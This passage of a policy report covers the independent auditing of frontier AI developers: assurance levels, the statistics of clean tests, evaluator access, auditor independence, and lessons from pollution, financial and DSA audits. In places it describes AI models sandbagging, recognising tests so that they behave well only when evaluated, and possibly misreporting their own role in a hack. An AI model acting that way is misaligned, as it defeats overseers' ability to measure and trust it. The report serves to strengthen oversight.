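For that reason, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 only as a minimum for frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon. They suggest that "leading" could mean any company that had a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. An AAL-2 auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence and can catch sloppy work, selective reporting of test results, and gaps between policy and practice. AAL-2 requires agreed methods and better ways of protecting secrets, but no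 new technology.

The two highest levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, need new technology. At AAL-3, an auditor has to rule out a hidden training run by accounting for how the company used its computing power, which is technically difficult. This level also requires several accredited auditors paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 would require computer chips that provide trustworthy evidence of what they have run, and inspectors might take some apart to look for tampering. Brundage and colleagues compare this level to the verification of arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check an agreement on AI safety. The forecasts for both levels depended on large investments beginning soon.

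### One safety claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that none of its models gives anyone useful help with making a biological weapon.

At AAL-1, a small team gets three weeks with the company's main model. The model gives no useful help with the filters on but answers several of the questions with them off, so the claim depends on the filters. The team can report both results, but it has to take the company's word that customers get the same model and that nobody uses the unfiltered version.

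An AAL-2 team spends several months on the same claim. It repeats a sample of the company's virology tests and finds that the company published the best of five results. It checks whether the release followed the company's policy, interviews the biosecurity staff, and looks for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It compares statistical patterns in the outputs of the tested model and the public one to confirm that the models match. But if researchers keep an unfiltered model on a separate cluster and it doesn't appear in the sampled records, the team may never learn of it.

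At AAL-3, auditors can examine every model, and a large undisclosed training run would show up as unexplained computing time. They also see when the company loosens a filter. A company determined to deceive them could still try to tamper with the monitoring tools, perhaps with outside help.

AAL-4 auditors assume that the company might do that. They check the hardware, arrive at short notice, and offer rewards to employees who report undisclosed computing power. These checks should reveal even a fairly small hidden copy of the model without filters. Only at this level would the word "none" in the company's claim have strong support.

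### What a clean test can rule out

Even a tester with full access to a model can try only so many questions. Suppose the model fails in a share *p* of uses, and a tester runs *n* independent trials without seeing a failure. The largest failure rate that still fits this result at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce *n* clean trials 5 percent of the time:

1. (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
2. *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
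3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate may still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. Ruling out rates above one in a million would take about three million clean trials.

Tests of long tasks are usually far smaller. UK AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol 35 times in its July hacking test. If every run had been clean, the institute could have ruled out only failure rates above about 8 percent.

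The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. If a tester rewords 30 questions 100 times each, the 3,000 trials may contain little more information than 30, and the upper limit would be closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

Deliberate attackers make the problem worse because they look for failures. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a filter, someone who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker can then reuse and share the successful prompt, and the filter may fail nearly every time someone uses it.

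The calculation is also unreliable for models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem O'Brien describes in *Evaluation Awareness*. Suppose a model recognises nine out of ten tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 300 of the 3,000 clean trials provide evidence about real use, and the upper limit rises to 1 percent, or 10,000 failures in a million uses. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence about real use.

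More trials of the same kind can't solve this problem, so Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. They could then look for signs that a model had recognised a test, though these methods may miss unfamiliar behaviour, as the lie detectors did.

### Why companies limit access

Companies have good reasons to be careful with their models and records. Every outsider with a copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. Training methods are valuable to competitors, and Apollo Research acknowledges that a deep inspection of how a company trains its models would involve some of the most sensitive intellectual property in the world. Even ordinary queries carry some risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used them to extract training data and to reproduce a model's abilities in another model.

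Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that malicious actors could use some of the information relevant to the company's safety work. Evaluators' own materials carry the same risk, since a good biosecurity test and its answer key may contain knowledge that nobody should publish. Brundage and colleagues note that privacy law also restricts access to some datasets and that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

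Companies also worry about delay. An AAL-2 audit takes months, and a company that waited for a new one before each release could fall behind its competitors. But auditors don't have to repeat everything each time. Brundage and colleagues propose a thorough review, once or twice a year, of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new release or an incident would trigger a narrower review, and automated monitoring would cover the parts that change daily. Evaluators who already work inside the company would also have less to learn before each release.

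### How can outsiders inspect secrets without copying them?

The simplest method is to have auditors work at the company's offices or on monitored company laptops, so that files never leave its control. Companies negotiating a merger use "clean rooms", isolated physical or digital spaces where outsiders can analyse confidential material without taking it away. They also use "clean teams", whose members see the material but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

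An audit firm can divide its staff in a similar way. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. This limits how much any one person could leak, but also makes mistakes harder for colleagues to spot.

Technical methods could reduce the need for trust on both sides. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) points out that evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as their test questions. A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can run the evaluator's test on the company's model without showing either side the other's material. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI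 on Nvidia chips. According to Brundage and colleagues, the trials had so far used only small models not in commercial use.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) examines similar safeguards for remote evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI system could analyse or summarise information for the auditor if it is too sensitive to show them. The auditor would then have to trust the summary, which is a poor basis for a finding if the company controls the AI system.

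Together, these methods address most of the objections to giving a few outsiders access. They are less useful for deciding what those outsiders may publish. Secure rooms keep documents from leaking, but a detailed public report can reveal the same secrets.

### What access did evaluators receive in 2025 and 2026?

Access for a few evaluators improved quickly in 2026. A few already had more access than ordinary users before then, such as Apollo, which tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.

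Some evaluators have gained access to internal documents. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026). In its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR also drew on five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Separately, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR probably could not have found them just by reading Anthropic's description of those systems.

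METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, during an assessment from 16 February to 16 March.

The investigation of the Hugging Face hack shows how much the length of a visit and the choice of records can matter. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers were due to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set. They ended up with six days, about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and in-depth conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The extra material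 led them to expand and revise their report significantly.

The investigators still faced limits. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, which did not include how well the company's safeguards had worked. They could request data but not retrieve it directly from OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut down, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution after a hack, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would do the same thing again.

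Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, too much for three people to read in six days, so the investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was one of the models that had taken part in the hack, and METR could not rule out that it had given a misleading account. With more time, people could have checked more of its work.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Their access roughly matches that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed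 beforehand, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how little of what a checker sees may reach the public. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader right than it had described in October. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. This may be a good reason, especially in a report about how to do AI research faster, but it leaves outsiders having to trust METR's judgment without being able to check it.

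On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo and METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give outsiders the same access as an employee.

These arrangements go well beyond AAL-1 in some respects, but there is no agreed minimum. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, acknowledges no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that access may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions.

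### When does a finding expire?

An auditor's finding applies to the model and safeguards the auditor examined, and the company may change either the next day. Brundage and colleagues call it configuration drift when a model's tools or filters change but the model itself stays the same.

Changes to the model can also undo much of the statistical evidence. Suppose a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure and the company then retrains it. The auditor has to start counting again from zero, unless they have good reason to think that the relevant behaviour stayed the same. After 100 clean trials of the new version, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, 30 times the earlier upper limit.

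Brundage and colleagues want audit certificates to specify the conditions for staying valid, such as the model version, the safety settings, and how customers access the model. A certificate would also define which changes require a new review. If monitoring detected one, the certificate would be suspended or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change. Information security and aviation already have versions of this system, in which organisations must keep meeting the conditions of their certificates.

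Financial auditors have thresholds for deciding which changes matter, but AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change in a model's abilities should trigger a review. Reviewing every small update would keep auditors constantly checking trivial changes, but reviewing only large ones would let a company make 20 small updates that together turned a safe product into a dangerous one.

Until such a system exists, auditors can at least date their findings precisely. METR put the dates of its assessment at the top of its February-to-March risk report. A reader in December can see that the report can't be used to judge the safety of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, released that summer.

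## Why do paid auditors go easy on clients, and what has corrected it?

Paid auditors go easy on clients when they are likely to lose more from a strict report than from a lenient one. The best evidence on how to change this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Auditors there reported pollution far more honestly once factories could no longer choose or pay them and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Financial auditing since the Enron scandal suggests that inspecting auditors helps even when the client still pays. The EU's audits of large online platforms have been less successful, partly because nobody has settled what the law requires of the platforms.

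### When does leniency pay?

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client and has to decide whether to report it in full. Leniency pays when

*q* × *f* × *T* > *p* × *L*

where:

- *q* is the chance that a strict report loses the client;
- *f* is the yearly profit from that client;
- *T* is the number of years of business at stake;
- *p* is the chance that someone exposes a lenient report;
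- *L* is what the auditor loses if that happens, through fines, lawsuits and the departure of other clients.

For an imaginary audit firm, let *q* be 0.3, *f* $2 million, *T* five years and *L* $10 million:

1. Strictness costs the firm 0.3 × $2 million × 5 = $3 million on average.
2. Leniency costs it *p* × $10 million on average.
3. The two are equal when *p* = 3/10, or 30 percent.

If the chance of exposure is below 30 percent, the audit firm makes more money by going easy on the client. The real chance may be much lower, because people often re-examine an audit only after something has gone visibly wrong.

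Few auditors would make this calculation consciously. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. The condition also leaves out the new clients that a reputation for leniency may attract, which would make leniency even more profitable.

Each common remedy changes a different term:

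| Remedy | Change in the example | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% |
| An outside body chooses the auditor | *q* falls from 0.3 to 0 | 0% |
| The auditor may not sell consulting to the client | *f* falls from $2 million to $1 million | 15% |
| The client must change audit firms sooner | *T* falls from 5 years to 2 | 12% |
| The auditor faces larger penalties or loses its licence | *L* rises from $10 million to $30 million | 10% |
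| A second team repeats some of the work | *p* rises | Still 30%, but exposure is more likely |

Small changes achieve little. SB 1047 seems to have set a maximum penalty of $50,000 for an auditor's first violation, which would lower the break-even chance of exposure only from 30 to 29.9 percent. Repeating one audit in five would not be enough by itself either, because a 20 percent chance of exposure is still below the break-even point.

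Paying the auditor from a central fund reduces *q* only if someone other than the client chooses the auditor.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits of highly polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. Auditors had to be certified, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report.

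Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably inventing some of their readings.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a reformed system and left 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

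1. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds, but not which readings the colleges would check.
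4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings, without warning the auditors, at a sample of plants under the old system. This let the researchers compare false reporting under the two systems.

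Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Auditors reported most readings as just under the limit, which would show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
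| Particle readings at 75–100% of the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings, across all pollutants, that auditors reported as compliant | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at plants under the reformed system, so the improvement cannot have come entirely from the scheme attracting firms that were more honest.

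Factories in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old system. The reduction was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the highest 1 percent of readings roughly halves the estimate.

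Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was only slightly over. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants a much stronger reason to clean up than they gave the others.

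### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot show which part of the reform made auditors honest, because random assignment, central payment and repeat checks began together at the same plants.

The evidence for the accuracy bonus, which began a year later, is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, and did not rise similarly at the other plants. The bonus probably helped, but the researchers did not randomly choose who received it, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed. They also found tentative signs that repeat checks worked on their own, since at plants under the old system, auditors who had recently faced a check reported more accurately.

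Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the checks. If nobody repeated the measurements, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. If the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples, even an auditor with no reason to please the factory might invent the results.

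The evidence counts against relying only on limits to how long an auditor can work for a plant. Gujarat already made plants change auditors after three years, but a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another, and false reporting was still widespread.

The researchers roughly estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that results could weaken over a longer period, for example if auditors began to collude with the people checking them.

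In 2015, the Gujarat regulator began requiring random assignment of auditors, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. In August 2025, India issued national rules that also require random assignment and let the government bar dishonest auditors, but leave fees to later guidelines (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). The rules also refer to audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the company, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. They let an official's findings override an auditor's, but do not appear to require routine repeat measurements like those in the experiment.

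### Enron and the inspection of financial auditors

Enron, an American energy company that hid debts in partnerships kept off its books, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing. A strict report would have endangered both sources of income.

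Andersen also had a lot to lose. Its staff destroyed Enron documents, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. It then stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then the firm had collapsed.

The risk of losing the entire firm was not enough to keep its auditors strict. They may have thought they were unlikely to be caught. The decision-makers' incentives may also have differed from the firm's, since a partner whose career depends on one large client can gain from leniency while thousands of colleagues share the risk.

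Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which changed several terms of the condition:

- Auditors may no longer sell many kinds of consulting to companies they audit, which reduces *f*.
- The lead partner on an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years. This reduces *T* for the partner, but the firm can keep the client.
- A committee of independent directors, not the company's managers, hires the auditor. This should reduce *q*, though the company still pays.
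- A new non-profit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them, which raises *p* and *L*.

Congress did not require companies to change audit firms, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had testified in favour of requiring this.

### Did the reforms improve financial audits?

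The evidence is strongest for inspection. The PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on audits of internal controls, the checks companies use to keep their accounts accurate, because auditors were reporting fewer and fewer serious weaknesses. Defond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits*, found that after inspectors reported more faults in these audits, auditors issued more adverse opinions, which warn investors that a company's controls are seriously weak. The increase could also mean that auditors had become too cautious, but they had previously seemed too lenient.

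It seems to matter who inspects auditors. Before the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) was created in 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* compares the results of both systems with several signs of a poor audit, such as later corrections to a client's accounts. It found that the PCAOB's reports distinguished good auditors from poor ones, but found no evidence that the firms' reviews of one another did.

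Inspections also work better when auditors cannot predict them. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort* reports that audit teams often know which of their audits their own firm will inspect and work harder on those. After a good rating, their effort falls back to its earlier level. Gujarat's unannounced checks avoided this problem.

Inspecting auditors more often may improve audits but also raise fees. The PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller firms every three years. *The Unintended Consequences of the Frequency of PCAOB Inspection* reports that, outside the four largest firms, clients of auditors inspected every year may get better audits but pay significantly higher fees. The firms inspected every year are also larger, so inspection frequency may not explain the whole difference.

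The number of faults that inspectors report can also mislead, because a fall could mean either that auditors have become stricter with clients or that inspectors have become easier on auditors. Inspectors recently reported a sharp fall in serious deficiencies at the four largest firms. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) casts doubt on better auditing as the explanation, partly because the PCAOB published no analysis of the improvement, although it had published one the year before.

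The effects of limiting consulting and rotating partners are less clear. Studies disagree about whether auditors who earned large consulting fees before 2002 were more lenient. Studies of partner rotation have found some benefit in China but little in the United States. Because the American reforms came in one law, simple comparisons of audits before and after 2002 cannot separate their effects. After a rotation, the firm still depends on the client for future fees, so the new partner may face the same pressure from colleagues as the old one.

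### Vague duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor's hardest job is judging whether a platform has properly assessed and reduced "systemic risks" to matters such as public health, civic debate and fundamental rights. Neither the DSA nor earlier practice establishes how much a platform must do to protect civic debate, whereas a pollution auditor can check a factory's emissions against a fixed limit.

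The first reports, from late 2024, covered 19 services. Three of the largest accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, wrote 17 of the reports. The auditors did find faults, giving 18 of the 19 services an adverse or qualified overall opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*, an article by KPMG staff.

The auditors were much more lenient, however, on systemic risks. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 reports and found that only X received any negative conclusion on its systemic-risk duties. Auditors mostly checked whether a platform had documented a process for assessing risks. For example, although platforms must carry out a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on risk, at least three auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this instead of judging whether a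 particular launch had needed one.

Some auditors let the client define the rule. Holznagel (2025) points out in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY agreed with Meta not to give opinions on legal interpretation. The law requires Facebook to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and EY used Meta's own definition of "frequently", which starts with a 24-hour block after seven violations in a year. An auditor who accepts such definitions checks only whether the company follows its own reading of the law.

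Auditors can therefore test the same vague duty differently and still all pass their clients. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms handled a rule on disclosing paid content by influencers. The auditors interpreted the rule differently, and some tested it more rigorously than others, but all eight platforms passed.

Auditors also avoided the most technical questions. EY's report on YouTube declined to give any assurance about the design, operation or monitoring of the platform's algorithms. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. It explains that the auditors used techniques from financial auditing, such as reading documents, interviewing managers and watching staff follow a procedure. These work well for controls that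 change slowly, but a recommendation algorithm responds differently to every user.

A platform's own explanations may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research on test accounts that had never commented on TikTok. For 34 percent of the videos it recommended to these accounts, TikTok gave the reason that they had "commented on similar videos". An auditor who only read TikTok's description of its system would have missed this error. The researchers propose using simulated users to test what platforms show people, which is closer to model evaluation than to accounting.

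### X changes its auditor

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was stricter than the others. It concluded that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these points, citing legal uncertainty and an open investigation by the European Commission. X then hired BDO for the second audit.

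BDO gave no conclusion on duties the Commission was investigating. Auditors had done the same for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first round, following guidance from an industry group to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. The auditors argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Albert suspects that they also feared liability if the Commission later disagreed with them. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that justifies these gaps and argues that auditors should look especially hard at duties under investigation.

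X's strict auditor lost the client, which is the outcome the term *q* describes. X may have had other reasons for the change, and strict auditors do not always lose their clients. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) report that FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for a second year in a row. Of the 19 services in the first round, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors by the second. But most of the others had received favourable conclusions on systemic risks, so the fact that they kept their auditors shows little about whether they would have kept stricter ones.

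These audits will soon apply to a frontier developer. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). The audit will cover ChatGPT's effects on its users and the public, so it will not replace a review of OpenAI's unreleased models.

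### Which lessons carry over to frontier AI?

Outside selection is the remedy most worth copying, because it works even when exposure is unlikely. If an AI auditor wrongly accepts a company's claim that a risk is low, nothing may go wrong for years, and if something does, experts may disagree about whether the auditor should have foreseen it. If the chance of exposure were 1 percent, the auditor in the earlier example would have to stand to lose more than $300 million before strictness became more profitable than leniency. A small auditor would go bankrupt well before paying that much, so a larger fine would not deter it further. Outside selection removes the reward for leniency by reducing *q* to zero, so nobody has to prove the auditor wrong.

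Random assignment would be harder with only about five frontier developers and few qualified auditors. The draw might include only two or three eligible firms, so a developer could guess which auditor was likely to come next. Auditors would also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in fields where this is costly. A long assignment creates little pressure to be lenient if the developer cannot end it early or influence who comes next. But a developer might still reward a friendly auditor with other contracts, and a fixed fee gives a lazy auditor no reason to work hard.

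A central fund should be fairly easy to set up. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-level audit costs $1 million or more, so five a year might cost at least $5 million, which frontier developers could easily afford together. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for waiting periods before people move between auditors and those companies.

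Having few clients makes repeat checks easier. Gujarat's inspectors could repeat only a fifth of the readings, but with five or so audits a year, a second team could re-examine part of every one. It could check whether the company ran the tests it had promised, or repeat a sample of hacking tests on the same version of the model with the same settings. The results would not match exactly, because models behave differently from run to run, but a large gap would need an explanation. Repeating the work would not verify a judgment that the remaining risk was acceptable, because the second team would have only its own opinion to compare with the auditor's.

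Brundage and colleagues also recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw accreditation. But if only three firms can audit a frontier developer, the regulator may hesitate to ban one even after serious misconduct. Smaller sanctions, such as fines, closer supervision or removing an individual auditor, would be easier to impose and therefore more credible.

None of these remedies would define what counts as safe enough. The DSA's auditors had technical expertise, a right to the platforms' data and a legal duty to assess compliance, but they often adopted the client's definitions or checked only its paperwork. AI auditors would be under similar pressure if a law required them to judge whether safeguards were "adequate" without defining the term. Regulators could reduce that pressure by publishing examples of acceptable and unacceptable safeguards before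 the first audits. Until they can, auditors could at least state the standard they used and why they chose it, as FTI did when it applied readability tests to X's terms of service.

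## How independent are today's AI auditors and government testers?

Nobody able to examine a frontier model in late 2026 is fully independent of the developers. METR takes no money from them but can see very little without their permission. Apollo Research normally charges them for its work. Some of the large accounting and consulting firms buy the developers' products and help sell them. Government institutes charge no fee, but they also need the developers' permission, and politicians control their budgets and sometimes what they publish.

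### Who funds the evaluators?

METR gets most of its income from donations. Its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the EU's AI Office on loss of control.

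METR accepts a significant amount of free model use from developers. Its founder, Barnes, wrote in an older fundraising note that several developers provided this for general research even when METR was not evaluating their models. Such support can be worth a lot of money, as with the $400,000 of model use in METR's Hugging Face investigation. A developer could therefore set back METR's research by ending this support, even though it pays METR no fee.

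UK AISI is also one of METR's funders, so METR has a conflict of interest in reviewing the institute's failed July test. METR promises to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, so its review should mention this one.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and states that Apollo generally asks for the market rate. Apollo turns down work if the pay depends on the result, and it accepts no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not take part in evaluating it.

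Apollo used to be a non-profit, and its funding included a $2,178,700 grant recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research general support*. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. It raised money from investors and set up a separate product arm, starting with tools that monitor AI agents. The product arm prioritizes customers at the frontier of developing or using agents, so Apollo could evaluate a developer that also buys its products. Apollo's published conflict rules do not mention product sales. As a safeguard, it has reserved one board seat, and will later reserve a second, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first.

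Apollo Research charges fees but has not always been compliant. Its list of past work, *Scheming research*, records that in February 2026 it declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic still released the model.

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, is taking no payment for its current work at OpenAI, though OpenAI is covering the computing costs and providing equipment and a workspace. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, started work there under the same programme, but it is closer to a contractor than an auditor because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a sign of independence, but owners who might sell still have a reason to stay on good terms with a possible buyer.

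The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes outside audits and is working on standards for them. Its founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

Large professional firms have the opposite problem to the non-profits. No AI developer accounts for much of their income, but they have extensive commercial ties to developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024. Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would offer Claude to more than 470,000 staff. Accenture and Anthropic formed a joint business group the same year, and in 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture as an embedded evaluator. A firm that sells a developer's product risks losing that business, as well as the audit fee, if it writes a harsh report.

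*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, would rule out many of these arrangements. Under its conditions, a frontier developer should not own or govern an organisation that evaluates it from inside, or have other significant commercial business with that organisation. More than 100 people, including the heads of several testing organisations, signed the document.

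### Jobs, friends and donors

The Forum has also published a standard called AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio have begun to use it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard can make a captured evaluation look independent. He lists several gaps:

- the check on employment does not cover recent jobs at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers;
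- a competitor may control the evaluator as long as the evaluator discloses the ownership;
- the evaluator's donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies;
- no rule can stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will cost it access next time.

On Bak-Coleman's reading, a tester could meet the standard even if they had left the developer the year before, lived on grants from one of its investors, and received a job offer from the developer halfway through the evaluation. He also argues that the Forum's members are closely tied to the industry through billionaires, their foundations, and staff who move between the two. These are good reasons to tighten the rules, but they do not show that any particular evaluation was dishonest.

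METR provides better evidence of pressure in its own account of the *Frontier Risk Report*, its assessment of four developers in early 2026. METR acknowledges that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies and that this affected its decisions. It challenged relatively few of the companies' redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions. Its disclosures show that the prospect of future access can soften a report even when no fee is involved, although a captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish them.

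Working inside a company adds social pressure. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo warned that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to staff drinks on Fridays will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. But he also thinks auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Auditors can't easily get that access without risking such friendships. Rotating the individual auditors may help, though each new team would have to learn how the company works.

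*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic within the AI safety community, argues more broadly that evaluations by Apollo, METR and UK AISI have ended up helping AI companies. Companies do benefit from citing a respected tester at a launch. But METR found Anthropic's argument about automated research inadequate, and Apollo advised against releasing an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally. METR and Apollo would have had little reason to reach these conclusions if they existed only to help developers.

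### What do the contracts allow?

The published terms show how much control developers keep over the results.

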